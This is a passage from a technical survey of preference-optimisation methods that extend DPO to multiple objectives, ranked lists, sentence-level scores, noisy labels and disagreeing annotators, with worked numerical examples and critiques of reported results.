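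RACO provably converges only to points where the gradient of the weighted DPO loss is zero. It therefore has the same target as loss weighting and likewise averages probabilities instead of rewards. It can still reach a better solution, because a neural network's loss has many points with zero gradient and training usually stops before reaching any of them.

No gradient method can satisfy both labels on a conflicting pair. Raising the margin in favour of one response makes it more likely relative to the other, which lowers the loss for the dimension that prefers it and raises the loss for the other dimension. Any improvement in both has to come from other pairs.

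In their experiments on TL;DR, Chen and colleagues labelled the shorter summary in each pair as more concise, which put quality and conciseness in conflict on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. For each dimension, they used the model's log-probabilities to compute the average probability that it ranked the preferred summary higher. On a conflicting pair, the two probabilities add to 1. If 60% of the held-out pairs also conflict, the two averages can't add to more than 1.4, and both can rise only if the model gets better at ranking the pairs on which the dimensions agree.

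RACO raised both averages on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. Loss weighting and AMoPO, another method without reward models, generally improved the dimension with the higher weight at the other's expense. RACO also had the best Pareto front on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Clipping helped most when the weights were 0.8 and 0.2.

Results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails were less one-sided. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons against the baselines on every model, as judged by GPT-5.1. At lower weights it sometimes lost, with a win rate as low as 43%. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge's instructions put harmlessness first, while RACO often gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

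### Adding a response that is better on every dimension

When preference dimensions conflict over a pair of responses, each response is worse than the other on at least one dimension. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, avoid choosing between them by constructing a third response that is better on all dimensions. Their method, SIPO, uses the language model to generate candidates, then refines, evaluates and filters them. The SIPO code includes an option to generate candidates with multi-objective decoding (MOD).

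Suppose response A has rewards of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and response B has 1 for each. A is better when helpfulness has a weight above ⅔, and B is better below that. If the model can write a response C with rewards of 2.5 and 1.5, C beats both A and B at every weighting. When C is paired with A or B, both dimensions have the same preference label, so their gradients no longer point in opposite directions.

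Agnihotri and colleagues class SIPO as a method that relies on a single weighted reward. This hardly matters for the new pairs, because their ranking doesn't depend on the weights. A more serious limit is that C has to exist. If a user asks how to make a weapon, the details that make an answer helpful may also make it harmful. The new pairs also don't show whether A is better than B, which the model still needs to learn for prompts where it can't find a better response. And if the evaluation favours, say, long answers on every dimension, the dimensions would agree on SIPO's pairs for the wrong reason.

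### Training one model on the hardest weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt (for example, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). It uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but it addresses which weightings to train on, a choice that arises for any model of this kind.

Earlier methods draw the training weights from a fixed distribution. A usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that add to 1. With two dimensions, parameters of (1, 1) make every weighting equally likely, (5, 5) favours even splits, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. MAESTRO learns these parameters, α, by solving

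maximise over the model, minimise over α: E[Σ w_k J_k], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Each round first moves α towards the weightings on which the model earns least, then trains the model on weights from the new distribution. The update is

α_i ← α_i · e^(−η g_i)

where g_i estimates how much the average reward would rise if α_i increased, and η is a learning rate. Fixed bounds on α keep the weights spread out. Without that spread, training would focus on the single worst weighting and jump whenever a different one became the worst. For this update only, MAESTRO scores responses by a smoothed version of their rank within the batch, so that a dimension with numerically larger rewards doesn't dominate.

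The weighting with the lowest reward may not be the one that needs more training. In the example of A, B and C at the start of this section, even a perfect model gets a weighted reward of only 0.5 at equal weights, against 1 when one dimension has all the weight. MAESTRO would keep returning to equal weights because the reward there can't rise above 0.5. Measuring the gap between the model's reward and the best possible reward would avoid this, but finding that best reward requires training a separate model for each weighting.

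Even so, adapting the distribution helped in the experiments, which used the old model Llama-2-7B. Of three fixed distributions, (5, 5) was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. It also still outperformed other methods when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, whereas RiC's results fell sharply. The five baselines did not include MO-ODPO, the DPO-based alternative, which draws its training weights from a fixed Dirichlet distribution that developers tune for each task.

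### Predicting conflict before training

If two dimensions rarely conflict, a developer can skip these methods and train one model for both. In September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to check for conflict in advance, the conflict rate and the score correlation. The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which the two dimensions favour different responses. For the score correlation, the reference model writes one response to each of 400 prompts, and a reward model scores each response on both dimensions. The correlation measures whether responses that score high on one dimension also tend to score high on the other.

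The table lists these measures alongside the results of their MODPO runs, which always paired helpfulness with a second dimension. Improvements are relative to the reference model.

| Second dimension | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings that improved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
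| HelpSteer: longer responses | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 on helpfulness |
| HelpSteer: shorter responses | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The conflict rate ordered the dimensions correctly on HelpSteer, which people scored. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, both measures suggested that the dimensions were compatible, but no weighting improved both dimensions. Repetitive responses explain at least part of this failure, so the measures may have been less wrong than the table suggests.

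The conflict rate is also closer to what DPO learns from, because it compares two responses to the same prompt, while the correlation compares responses to different prompts. If some prompts are easier than others, scores on every dimension will rise and fall together, and the correlation will be high even if one of two answers to an easy prompt scores higher on one dimension and lower on another. This may be why the correlation for shorter responses was slightly positive even though 77% of pairs conflicted.

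The conflict rate is also limited, because it counts a pair the same whether the dimensions disagree slightly or strongly. The results come from one training run per weighting and only seven pairs of dimensions, so they support using the conflict rate as little more than a quick first check. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend looking at both measures, then checking the trained models' outputs for length and repetition.

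### Are conflicting pairs useful or harmful?

Li and colleagues argue that pairs on which the dimensions conflict push the model in opposite directions and limit improvement of the Pareto front. Some researchers therefore train mainly on pairs where the dimensions agree. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in November in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*.

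Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses which labels to buy when annotation is expensive. It treats each combination of a pair and a dimension as a separate question, so it may ask which response is safer without asking which is more helpful. The score for a question is

|q − p_k| × novelty

where q is the model's current probability that the first response is better, and p_k is a small auxiliary model's estimate that dimension k favours it. The first factor is large if the label would probably contradict the model. The novelty factor is large if the gradient differs from those of earlier questions about the same dimension.

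Pairs on which the dimensions conflict tend to get high scores. Suppose the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Any value of q must differ from at least one of them by 0.35 or more. When the dimensions agree, q can match both estimates, and the score then falls to zero. Vu and colleagues conclude that filtering removes exactly the pairs that are sure to give the model a nonzero update. However, a large update isn't necessarily useful, since a wrong label also differs from a good model's prediction. The mathematics explains why OGC-DPO selects conflicting pairs, but experiments are needed to show whether they help.

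Vu and colleagues ran that experiment with three recent models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B, on three datasets. They collected 1,800 labels in each run. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the selected pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer, where any disagreement among five dimensions counted as a conflict. Replacing them with non-conflicting pairs lowered the average reward for every model on every dataset. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF for two of the models and small on the other two datasets.

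The consistent results across nine settings are good evidence against removing every conflict, and they fit DPO's poor results when trained on agreeing pairs in the MOPO experiments. They are also to be expected, because pairs on which the dimensions agree have the same labels at every weighting. Such pairs contain no information about how much harmlessness to give up for a gain in helpfulness, so a model trained only on them ends up with an arbitrary trade-off.

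But the experiment also favoured conflicting pairs. The same reward models labelled each dimension separately and then scored the trained models, so a conflict always reflected a real difference in the scores used for evaluation. Training used equal weights and RACO's clipped gradients, which are designed to handle conflicts. Human labels for each dimension would contain errors, so some apparent conflicts would be mistakes.

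The case for discounting conflicts is stronger when each pair has only one overall label. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study this setting for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. One image may be more attractive while the other matches the prompt better, but the dataset records only a winner. The researchers call the result "severe label noise" and argue that it produces conflicting gradients.

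Semi-DPO, the method in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, treats conflict between dimensions as noise but keeps the conflicting pairs. It borrows from semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled dataset with a larger unlabelled one. Pairs on which several reward models agree form the clean, labelled set. For the rest, Semi-DPO sets aside the original labels and has the model produce new ones, which can differ between the steps of image generation, according to the paper's project page. Text models have no equivalent steps, so that part of the method doesn't carry over directly to language.

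The noise here differs from random label flips. If an annotator cares equally about beauty and accuracy and picks the more beautiful image, the label may be right for the two dimensions combined but wrong as a judgement of accuracy. How often this happens depends on the two images, so a correction for random flips, such as rDPO, would not fix it. The annotator's weights are unrecorded and may also change from one pair to the next.

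Developers who have reliable labels for each dimension, and know what weights they want, have good reason to keep conflicting pairs. When each pair has only one overall label, relabelling or discounting conflicting pairs is easier to justify, but it discards whatever the annotators' choices revealed about the trade-off. Vu and colleagues tested only the first situation and Liu and colleagues only the second, so their opposite treatments of conflict don't contradict each other.

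## Learning from ranked lists and scored segments

Many preference datasets record more than which of two responses is better overall. UltraFeedback rates four responses to each prompt on several aspects, and some datasets score individual sentences. Developers usually reduce such data to pairs to use it with DPO. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a common recipe, which pairs the highest-rated response with a random one of the others and discards everything else. Other losses use the whole list or the sentence scores.

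### A target for the whole list

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, extend DPO to any number of responses. Write r_i for the implicit reward of response i. The model's share for that response is

P_i = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

With two responses, this is σ(m), as in DPO. Each preference dimension k has a target distribution p^(k), which divides a total of 1 among the responses. The objective weights mix these targets:

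p_i = Σ_k w_k p_i^(k)

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the mixed target and the model's shares:

loss = −Σ_i p_i log P_i

The loss pushes each response's implicit reward by p_i − P_i, so the reward rises if the response's share P_i is below its target p_i. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match, so the best margin between responses i and j is log(p_i/p_j). For two responses, the loss is the DPO loss with a soft label.

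Sun and colleagues call the method λ-DPO, after their symbol for the weights. They do not specify how to turn ratings into target distributions, but InfoNCA, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, includes a rule for when each response has a single rating. A response with rating s_i gets a share of the target proportional to e^(s_i/α), so a smaller α gives the top response a larger share. As α goes to zero, that share approaches one, and with two responses the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

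### Three responses scored on two dimensions

Suppose three responses have ratings out of 5 for helpfulness and truthfulness. The table uses α = 1 and equal weights. Its last column averages the ratings first and then converts the average into a target.

| Response | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Helpfulness target | Truthfulness target | Mixed target | Target from average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
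| A | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Response B has the highest average rating (4, against 3.5 for the others), yet the mixed target puts it last. At the start of training every response has a share of ⅓, so λ-DPO would push B down and the other two up. Like loss weighting, mixing targets averages probabilities instead of rewards, so a response that is good on both dimensions can rank below responses that are excellent on one. If α is above about 2.1, B comes first in the mixed target too, so the unspecified conversion can decide which response the model learns to prefer.

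The list can be reduced to one pair by choosing B for its average and rejecting A at random. This leaves out response C, although it was the most truthful. The pair also does not show that A was more helpful than B, or that B's average was only half a point higher.

Sun and colleagues draw the weights at random during training and write that users can later change the trade-off without retraining. But the model never receives the weights as input, so users can't adjust the trade-off after training. Because the loss is also linear in the weights, drawing them uniformly gives the same average loss as fixing them all at the same value.

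### Results on UltraFeedback

Sun and colleagues trained four open models, all from 2024 or earlier, and compared λ-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
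| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

The training data records preferences, but none of the benchmarks measures whether people or a judge model prefer the new responses. Two benchmarks, ARC and WSC273, account for about four fifths of Llama 3 8B's gain over DPO. WSC273 has only 273 questions, so the other models' gains of 3.3 to 3.7 points on it amount to nine or ten questions each.

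Mixing the dimensions improved accuracy only slightly. On Llama 3.2 1B, listwise training on any single dimension reached an average accuracy of 45.5% to 45.8%, and the equal mixture added about half a percentage point. A learned schedule for the weights raised the average to 46.8%, but Sun and colleagues had fitted the schedule to average accuracy on the same benchmarks. The ten weightings in their example schedule average about 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25 across the four dimensions. Because the loss is linear in the weights, drawing from that schedule gives the same expected loss as training with the average weights held fixed.

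Chen and colleagues tested longer lists more directly on Mistral-7B, now an old model. They raised the number of responses per prompt from two to four, keeping the best response in both cases. The average score across two benchmarks and two losses, InfoNCA and a related one, rose from 81.9 to 83.5.

Some of this benefit may come from the extra responses rather than the listwise loss. When Chen and colleagues paired the best response with each of the other three and used ordinary DPO, the model beat single-pair DPO in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 56.9% for InfoNCA. However, InfoNCA scored higher on both automatic benchmarks. Training on all six possible pairs did not help, with a win rate of 48.1%.

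### Errors in a ranking

A list offers more information than a pair, but an annotator has to make more distinctions to produce it. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, study what happens when the recorded ranking is wrong. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks: the best response from the full list, then the best of those left, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

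loss = −Σ_i log [e^(r_i) / Σ_{j≥i} e^(r_j)]

For two responses, this is again DPO. The robust version adds some of the loss on the worst possible ranking:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ · (loss on the worst ranking)

The worst ranking is the reverse of the model's current order, so finding it takes one sort. With two responses, the robust loss is cDPO with an assumed flip rate of ρ when the model's order matches the label, and plain DPO when it doesn't. The loss therefore limits large margins, but a flipped label that conflicts with the model's order keeps its full gradient weight.

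Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback's four-response lists and corrupted some of the rankings. They measured Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the model's ranking matches the clean one and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. The robust version used ρ = 0.05.

| Training rankings | DPO | Listwise | Robust listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest two responses swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
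| Lower response moved to the top in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Lower response moved to the top in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Training on ranked lists helped this model in every row, and the robust term helped when the rankings contained errors. With clean rankings, though, DPO did slightly better than both listwise losses on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Kendall's τ doesn't measure the size of the margins, so it can't show whether the robust term shrinks them too far.

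In another test, Qwen3-8B generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust term, going from two responses to four lowered the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 25.0% to 23.8%. With the robust term at ρ = 0.05, the same change raised the win rate from 27.7% to 28.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists require the reward model to make finer comparisons, which it gets wrong more often. Both differences are only about one percentage point, so this is weak evidence.

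### 2D-DPO scores every sentence

Because even a good response can contain a bad sentence, Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, divide the feedback by segment, which is roughly a sentence, and by aspect of quality. They took responses from HelpSteer2 and had GPT-4o rate each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They used a separate prompt for each aspect so that one rating would not influence another. They then combined the ratings into one score per sentence, using a weighted average with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the other three.

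These scores can enter the loss because a response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so its implicit reward splits into a part for each sentence. 2D-DPO then works as follows:

1. Rescale the sentence scores to run from 1 to 2.
2. Keep the N highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the N lowest-scoring of the rejected one, where N is the number of sentences in the shorter response.
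3. Pair the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected one, the next best with the next worst, and so on.
4. Apply the DPO loss to each pair of sentences, multiplying every token's log-ratio by its sentence's score.

If a_k and b_k are the implicit rewards of the two sentences in pair k, and s_k and t_k their scores, the loss is

loss = −Σ_k log σ(s_k a_k − t_k b_k)

The code also divides the scores by their average within each response, which keeps the overall strength of β the same.

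Li and colleagues want good sentences in the chosen response to gain most and bad sentences in the rejected response to lose most, but their formula achieves only the first aim. Suppose the chosen response has sentences scoring 4 and 2, and the rejected one has sentences scoring 3 and 0. At the start of training, after rescaling and averaging, the chosen sentences get upward pushes of 0.57 and 0.43. The rejected sentence that scored 3 gets a downward push of 0.64, while the one that scored 0 gets only 0.36, so training suppresses the better sentence more. Step 2 partly hides this problem when the rejected response is longer, because that response's best sentences are dropped.

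Both models date from 2024, so the results are no longer current. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. The middle column shows results using sentence scores for helpfulness alone.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | One aspect | Five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 29.1% | 31.1% | 31.5% |
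| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 31.7% | 31.8% | 32.1% |

The order is the same in every row, but most of the gaps are small. On Arena-Hard, the advantage over DPO is about one point, and the confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

### Flipped pairs and wrong sentence scores

Two kinds of error can affect 2D-DPO training. An error in a rescaled score changes how strongly training pushes on a sentence but not the direction, because these scores are always positive. If the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, training pushes every sentence in the wrong direction. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different remedy for each error.

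For flipped pairs, they apply rDPO's unbiased correction to the 2D-DPO loss, with γ as the flip rate. But their printed formula uses the same loss L in both terms, and

[(1 − γ)L − γL] / (1 − 2γ) = L

so it corrects nothing. The second term needs the loss with the two responses exchanged. If one response is longer than the other, exchanging them also changes which sentences step 2 keeps, so the selection has to be done again.

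For errors in sentence scores, Shashidhar and colleagues assume that noise always narrows the gap between the responses. They work with the original scale of 0 to 4, draw a number δ between 0 and 1, subtract it from the chosen sentences' scores and add it to the rejected ones'. Training minimises the average over δ of

−Σ_k log σ((s_k − δ)a_k − (t_k + δ)b_k)

This exposes the model to noise but does not remove any. Since δ averages ½, if the recorded scores of chosen sentences are already half a point too low, the method lowers them by another half point, much as cDPO smooths labels that flips have already weakened. An unbiased estimate of the scores would add the half point back. A chosen sentence with a score near zero can even get a negative multiplier, which pushes its probability down.

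The experiment used Pythia 6.9B, a model from 2023, and 6,400 prompts from the 2D-DPO dataset. Shashidhar and colleagues use "win rate" to mean the share of pairs on which the model correctly tells the chosen response from the rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Noise in the sentence scores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 58.9% |
| 2D-DPO | None | 43.3% |
| 2D-DPO | In evaluation only | 37.2% |
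| Robust 2D-DPO | In training and evaluation | 45.6% |

The robust version, trained on noisy scores, beat ordinary 2D-DPO by about eight points, but this is weak evidence of robustness. 2D-DPO was never trained on noisy scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm noise does without the new loss. The robust version also beat 2D-DPO without any noise, which suggests that something else differed between the runs.

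All three 2D-DPO results are worse than guessing, whereas Li and colleagues found that 2D-DPO told the responses apart more accurately than DPO. A fault in the set-up is a likely explanation. Plain DPO doesn't use sentence scores, so errors in them could not have affected its training. Shashidhar and colleagues did not test their correction for flipped pairs, and they leave errors in the scores for individual aspects to future work.

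### Do finer scores reduce noise?

Finer scores create more chances for error, but each error does less harm. Li and colleagues had five people check GPT-4's scores on 500 samples. The majority judged the scores right 84.7% of the time for completeness, 87.3% for helpfulness, 91.1% for clarity, 94.9% for correctness and 99.4% for safety. If these errors were independent, about 36% of sentences would have at least one wrong score. But completeness has a weight of 0.1, so a one-step error in it moves the rescaled score by only 0.025. Independent errors also partly cancel across a response, though a bias that affects every sentence, such as a preference for confident wording, would not.

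Finer labels help most clearly when each label can be checked. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels every sentence as factually correct or not. Its loss leaves out false sentences in the chosen response and true sentences in the rejected one, so training no longer rewards errors or penalises facts. 2D-DPO was meant to handle rejected responses the same way.

With Llama 3.1 8B and the same training data, leaving out those sentences raised the share of correct sentences from 68.4% to 77.5%. However, the model that judged correctness had also produced the training labels. FactScore, a separate measure of factual accuracy, rose from 23.4% to 25.6%, which is a safer estimate of the gain.

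PORT, a method by Zhu and colleagues, weights individual tokens without needing token-level labels. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by probability, then compares the ranks of tokens at the same position in the two responses. Where the rejected token ranks far above the chosen one, the label may be wrong, so PORT reduces the weight of that position. With 30% of labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, Qwen3-4B's win rate was 53.6% with PORT, 50.4% with rDPO and 46.3% with DPO.

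The gain may not come from weighting individual tokens, since SamS, which filters whole pairs, reached 53.8% in the same test. PORT's settings also give every position a weight between 1.11 and 2.02, so even the most suspect token counts for more than it does in DPO. Part of PORT's effect is therefore the same as raising β by about half, and a fair test would compare it with DPO at that higher β.

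## When annotators disagree rather than err

Corrections for noisy labels assume that each pair has a right answer and that some annotators get it wrong. If annotators instead disagree because they want different things, the minority's labels are accurate and need no correction. DPO can receive exactly the same data in both cases.

### One split, several explanations

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favour response A and 30% favour response B. This could happen because everyone prefers A but 30% of the labels were flipped by accident, or because 30% of people prefer B and nobody made a mistake. If the labels are pooled without a record of who gave them, a developer can't distinguish these two cases, however many labels they collect.

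In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this for a model that also lets people have no preference. If 40% of people prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin, A again gets 70% of the labels. Unless the labels are unanimous, they show the size of the split but not its cause. Soft labels have the same limit, since a label of 0.7 gives only the size of the split.

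### How pooling can reverse the average

Now suppose that 30% of people have a reward difference of +5 in favour of A, and 70% have a difference of −1, a mild preference for B. The average difference favours A:

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−1) = +0.8

If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a pooled label favours A is

0.3 × σ(5) + 0.7 × σ(−1) = 0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.486

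DPO's best margin is then about −0.06, so the model learns a slight preference for B. The sign reverses even though no annotator made a mistake. Random flips at a rate below 50% could not reverse it.

The reversal happens because pooling averages probabilities instead of rewards, as it does when DPO losses are summed over several preference dimensions. If the minority's reward difference rose from +5 to +50, the average difference would rise to 14.3, but the probability of a label for A would reach only 0.488.

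Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the effect as a reweighting of people. With normally distributed features, fitting a single linear reward to pooled choices weights each person's preferences in proportion to the average of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is that person's reward difference on a pair. This expression is 0.20 when d is 1 and 0.007 when d is 5, so people who choose more consistently get less weight.

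Whether that is unfair depends on what a difference of +5 means. In the Bradley-Terry model, it means only that the person picks A 99.3% of the time. Someone could be that consistent about a trivial matter, such as British spelling. The average is a sensible target only if reward differences measure how much people care, on a scale comparable from person to person.

### Why one shared model should target the average

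In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what a single model should aim for when people's preferences differ. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and assume that people of all types choose according to the same preference model. A developer may need one model for everyone because they can't tell which type a user belongs to, or because personalised answers would be wrong, for example on matters of fact or safety.

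Their argument for the average starts from the fact that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices. The choices therefore can't reveal the constants, so a rule for combining types should rank responses the same way whatever the constants are. Maximising the lowest reward fails this test. Suppose one type gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and a second type gives them 0 and 1. B has the higher lowest reward (1 against 0). If we add 5 to both of the second type's rewards, A has the higher lowest reward (2 against 1), although everyone still makes the same choices.

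Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that scores each response from the types' rewards for it passes only if it is a weighted sum of those rewards, plus a constant. The proof doesn't fix the weights. Weighting everyone equally gives the average, but the researchers acknowledge that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

With enough data, DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the response to another one drawn from the dataset. A subgroup can strongly object to the Borda winner, although *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive, and it still wins because pooled labels record how many people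 object but not how strongly.

The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Using rewards estimated from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions. The top answer changed for 136 of them.

### What two labels from the same person add

No method can reliably recover the average ranking from pooled labels alone. In the example, a population in which everyone had a difference of about −0.06 would produce the same labels as the divided one but would favour B on average. Shirali and colleagues prove the general result for any continuous preference model.

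Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. The majority preference on each pair then matches the average preference, so they fit a reward model that matches as many labels as possible instead of maximising likelihood. In simulations that did not impose symmetry, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method would not help in the +5/−1 example, where the majority preference is the opposite of the average.

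The alternative is to collect more information. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same person, even on different prompts, are enough for an approximate correction. DPO assumes that the chance of a label for A is σ(m), where m is the margin in favour of A. The corrected version uses

σ(m) + (α/2) · σ″(m) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, V is the variance of the reward difference across types, and α sets the strength of the correction. To estimate V, a separate model learns how often the same person makes a given pair of choices. The developer needs to know that two labels share an author, but not who the author is.

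In the example, V is 7.56. At the correct margin of 0.8, DPO predicts that 69% of labels favour A, while the true figure is 48.6%. The correction at α = 1 lowers the prediction to 38%. The paper's formula for estimating V also relies on an approximation and would give only about 2.4 here, which would make the prediction 59%. Both versions roughly halve DPO's error but don't remove it, because the approximation works best when types differ only a little. In a small simulation with three types, the correction moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average reward, and it worked better with α above its theoretical value of 1.

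### What full feedback allows

Suppose instead that one person of every type labels every pair, and that all K types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues then have a loss that recovers the best model exactly. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree and trains on

loss = −log σ(K · m)

where m is the margin in favour of the unanimous choice. This works because the odds of one person choosing A over B are e^d. Multiplying the odds for all K types gives the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B:

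e^(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) = e^(K × average difference)

DPO therefore fits K · m to K times the average difference, and m comes out right.

The drawback is the amount of data discarded. If the example is represented by ten annotator types, three with a difference of +5 and seven with −1, their labels would be unanimous on only about one pair in 10,000, so each usable pair would require roughly 100,000 labels. When the types did agree, they would almost always choose A, which is how the method recovers the average of +0.8.

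Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator and Bradley-Terry choices, any direct loss that reliably finds the best model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Direct losses depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign them. A developer can avoid the restriction by training a reward model for each type, averaging their rewards, relabelling the pairs and then running DPO. This uses all the data but requires enough labels from each type to train its reward model. The new labels should be soft, because hard labels would discard the size of the average difference in reward.

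The paper tested the unanimous-only loss on Llama 3 8B (2024) with three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. With this loss, the model's ranking of responses agreed with the true average preference on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on pooled labels. But the researchers redrew the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the test left out the method's main drawback, which is having to discard pairs on which annotators disagree.

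### Matching the spread of opinion

A developer may not want one answer for everyone. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, train a model to express each opinion as often as people in a group hold it. Their method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), has the model state a belief b before writing a response y to prompt x:

P(y|x) = Σ_b P(b|x) · P(y|b, x)

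One part of the loss fits the beliefs to the group's recorded opinions. The other part is DPO with the belief included in the prompt. A response supporting a minority view is then compared with others only in the context of that view, so opposite preferences no longer cancel out.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on survey questions about global issues, using Pythia-2.8B, a small, old model. They measured the distance between the model's stated beliefs and the real distribution of opinion, where 0 is a perfect match.

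| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had already learned the distribution fairly well, but DPO moved the model away from it. During DPO training, margins on pairs that favoured minority views were negative and kept falling, while under GDPO they rose. The belief part of the loss accounts for most of GDPO's closer match to the distribution, since the preference part alone improved the match only a little.

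GDPO needs data with explicit beliefs and a separate model for each group. Matching the group's distribution of preferences also doesn't ensure that each user gets the answer they prefer. With a 70/30 split, a user would get their preferred answer only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if the model always gave the majority's answer. GDPO is therefore better suited to tasks such as simulating a survey than to giving advice.

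### Limiting the worst-off group's regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, aim to protect whichever group a shared model serves worst. Their method, MinMax-DPO, must first find the groups, which it does by using expectation-maximisation to estimate each annotator's type. Some label-correction methods use the same algorithm to estimate whether each label is wrong.

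The method alternates between assigning annotators to types and training a separate DPO model for each type. Suppose the models have learned the two types in the example, and an annotator picks A. The probability that this person belongs to the 30% minority is

0.3 × 0.993 / (0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269) ≈ 0.61

It is 0.85 after a second such choice on a similar pair, and 0.96 after a third. The method therefore needs several labels from each person and a record of which labels came from the same person.

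It then trains one shared model to minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by using the shared model instead of its own best model. Training repeatedly raises the weight of the groups with the most regret. The arbitrary constants cancel because regret is the difference between two rewards for the same group.

If we ignore the KL penalty in the example, always answering A gives the majority a regret of 1, and always answering B gives the minority a regret of 5. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when the model answers A five times out of six, which gives each group a regret of 0.83. This result would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population instead of 30%, so a developer who chooses to minimise the largest regret is deciding that the size of a group doesn't matter.

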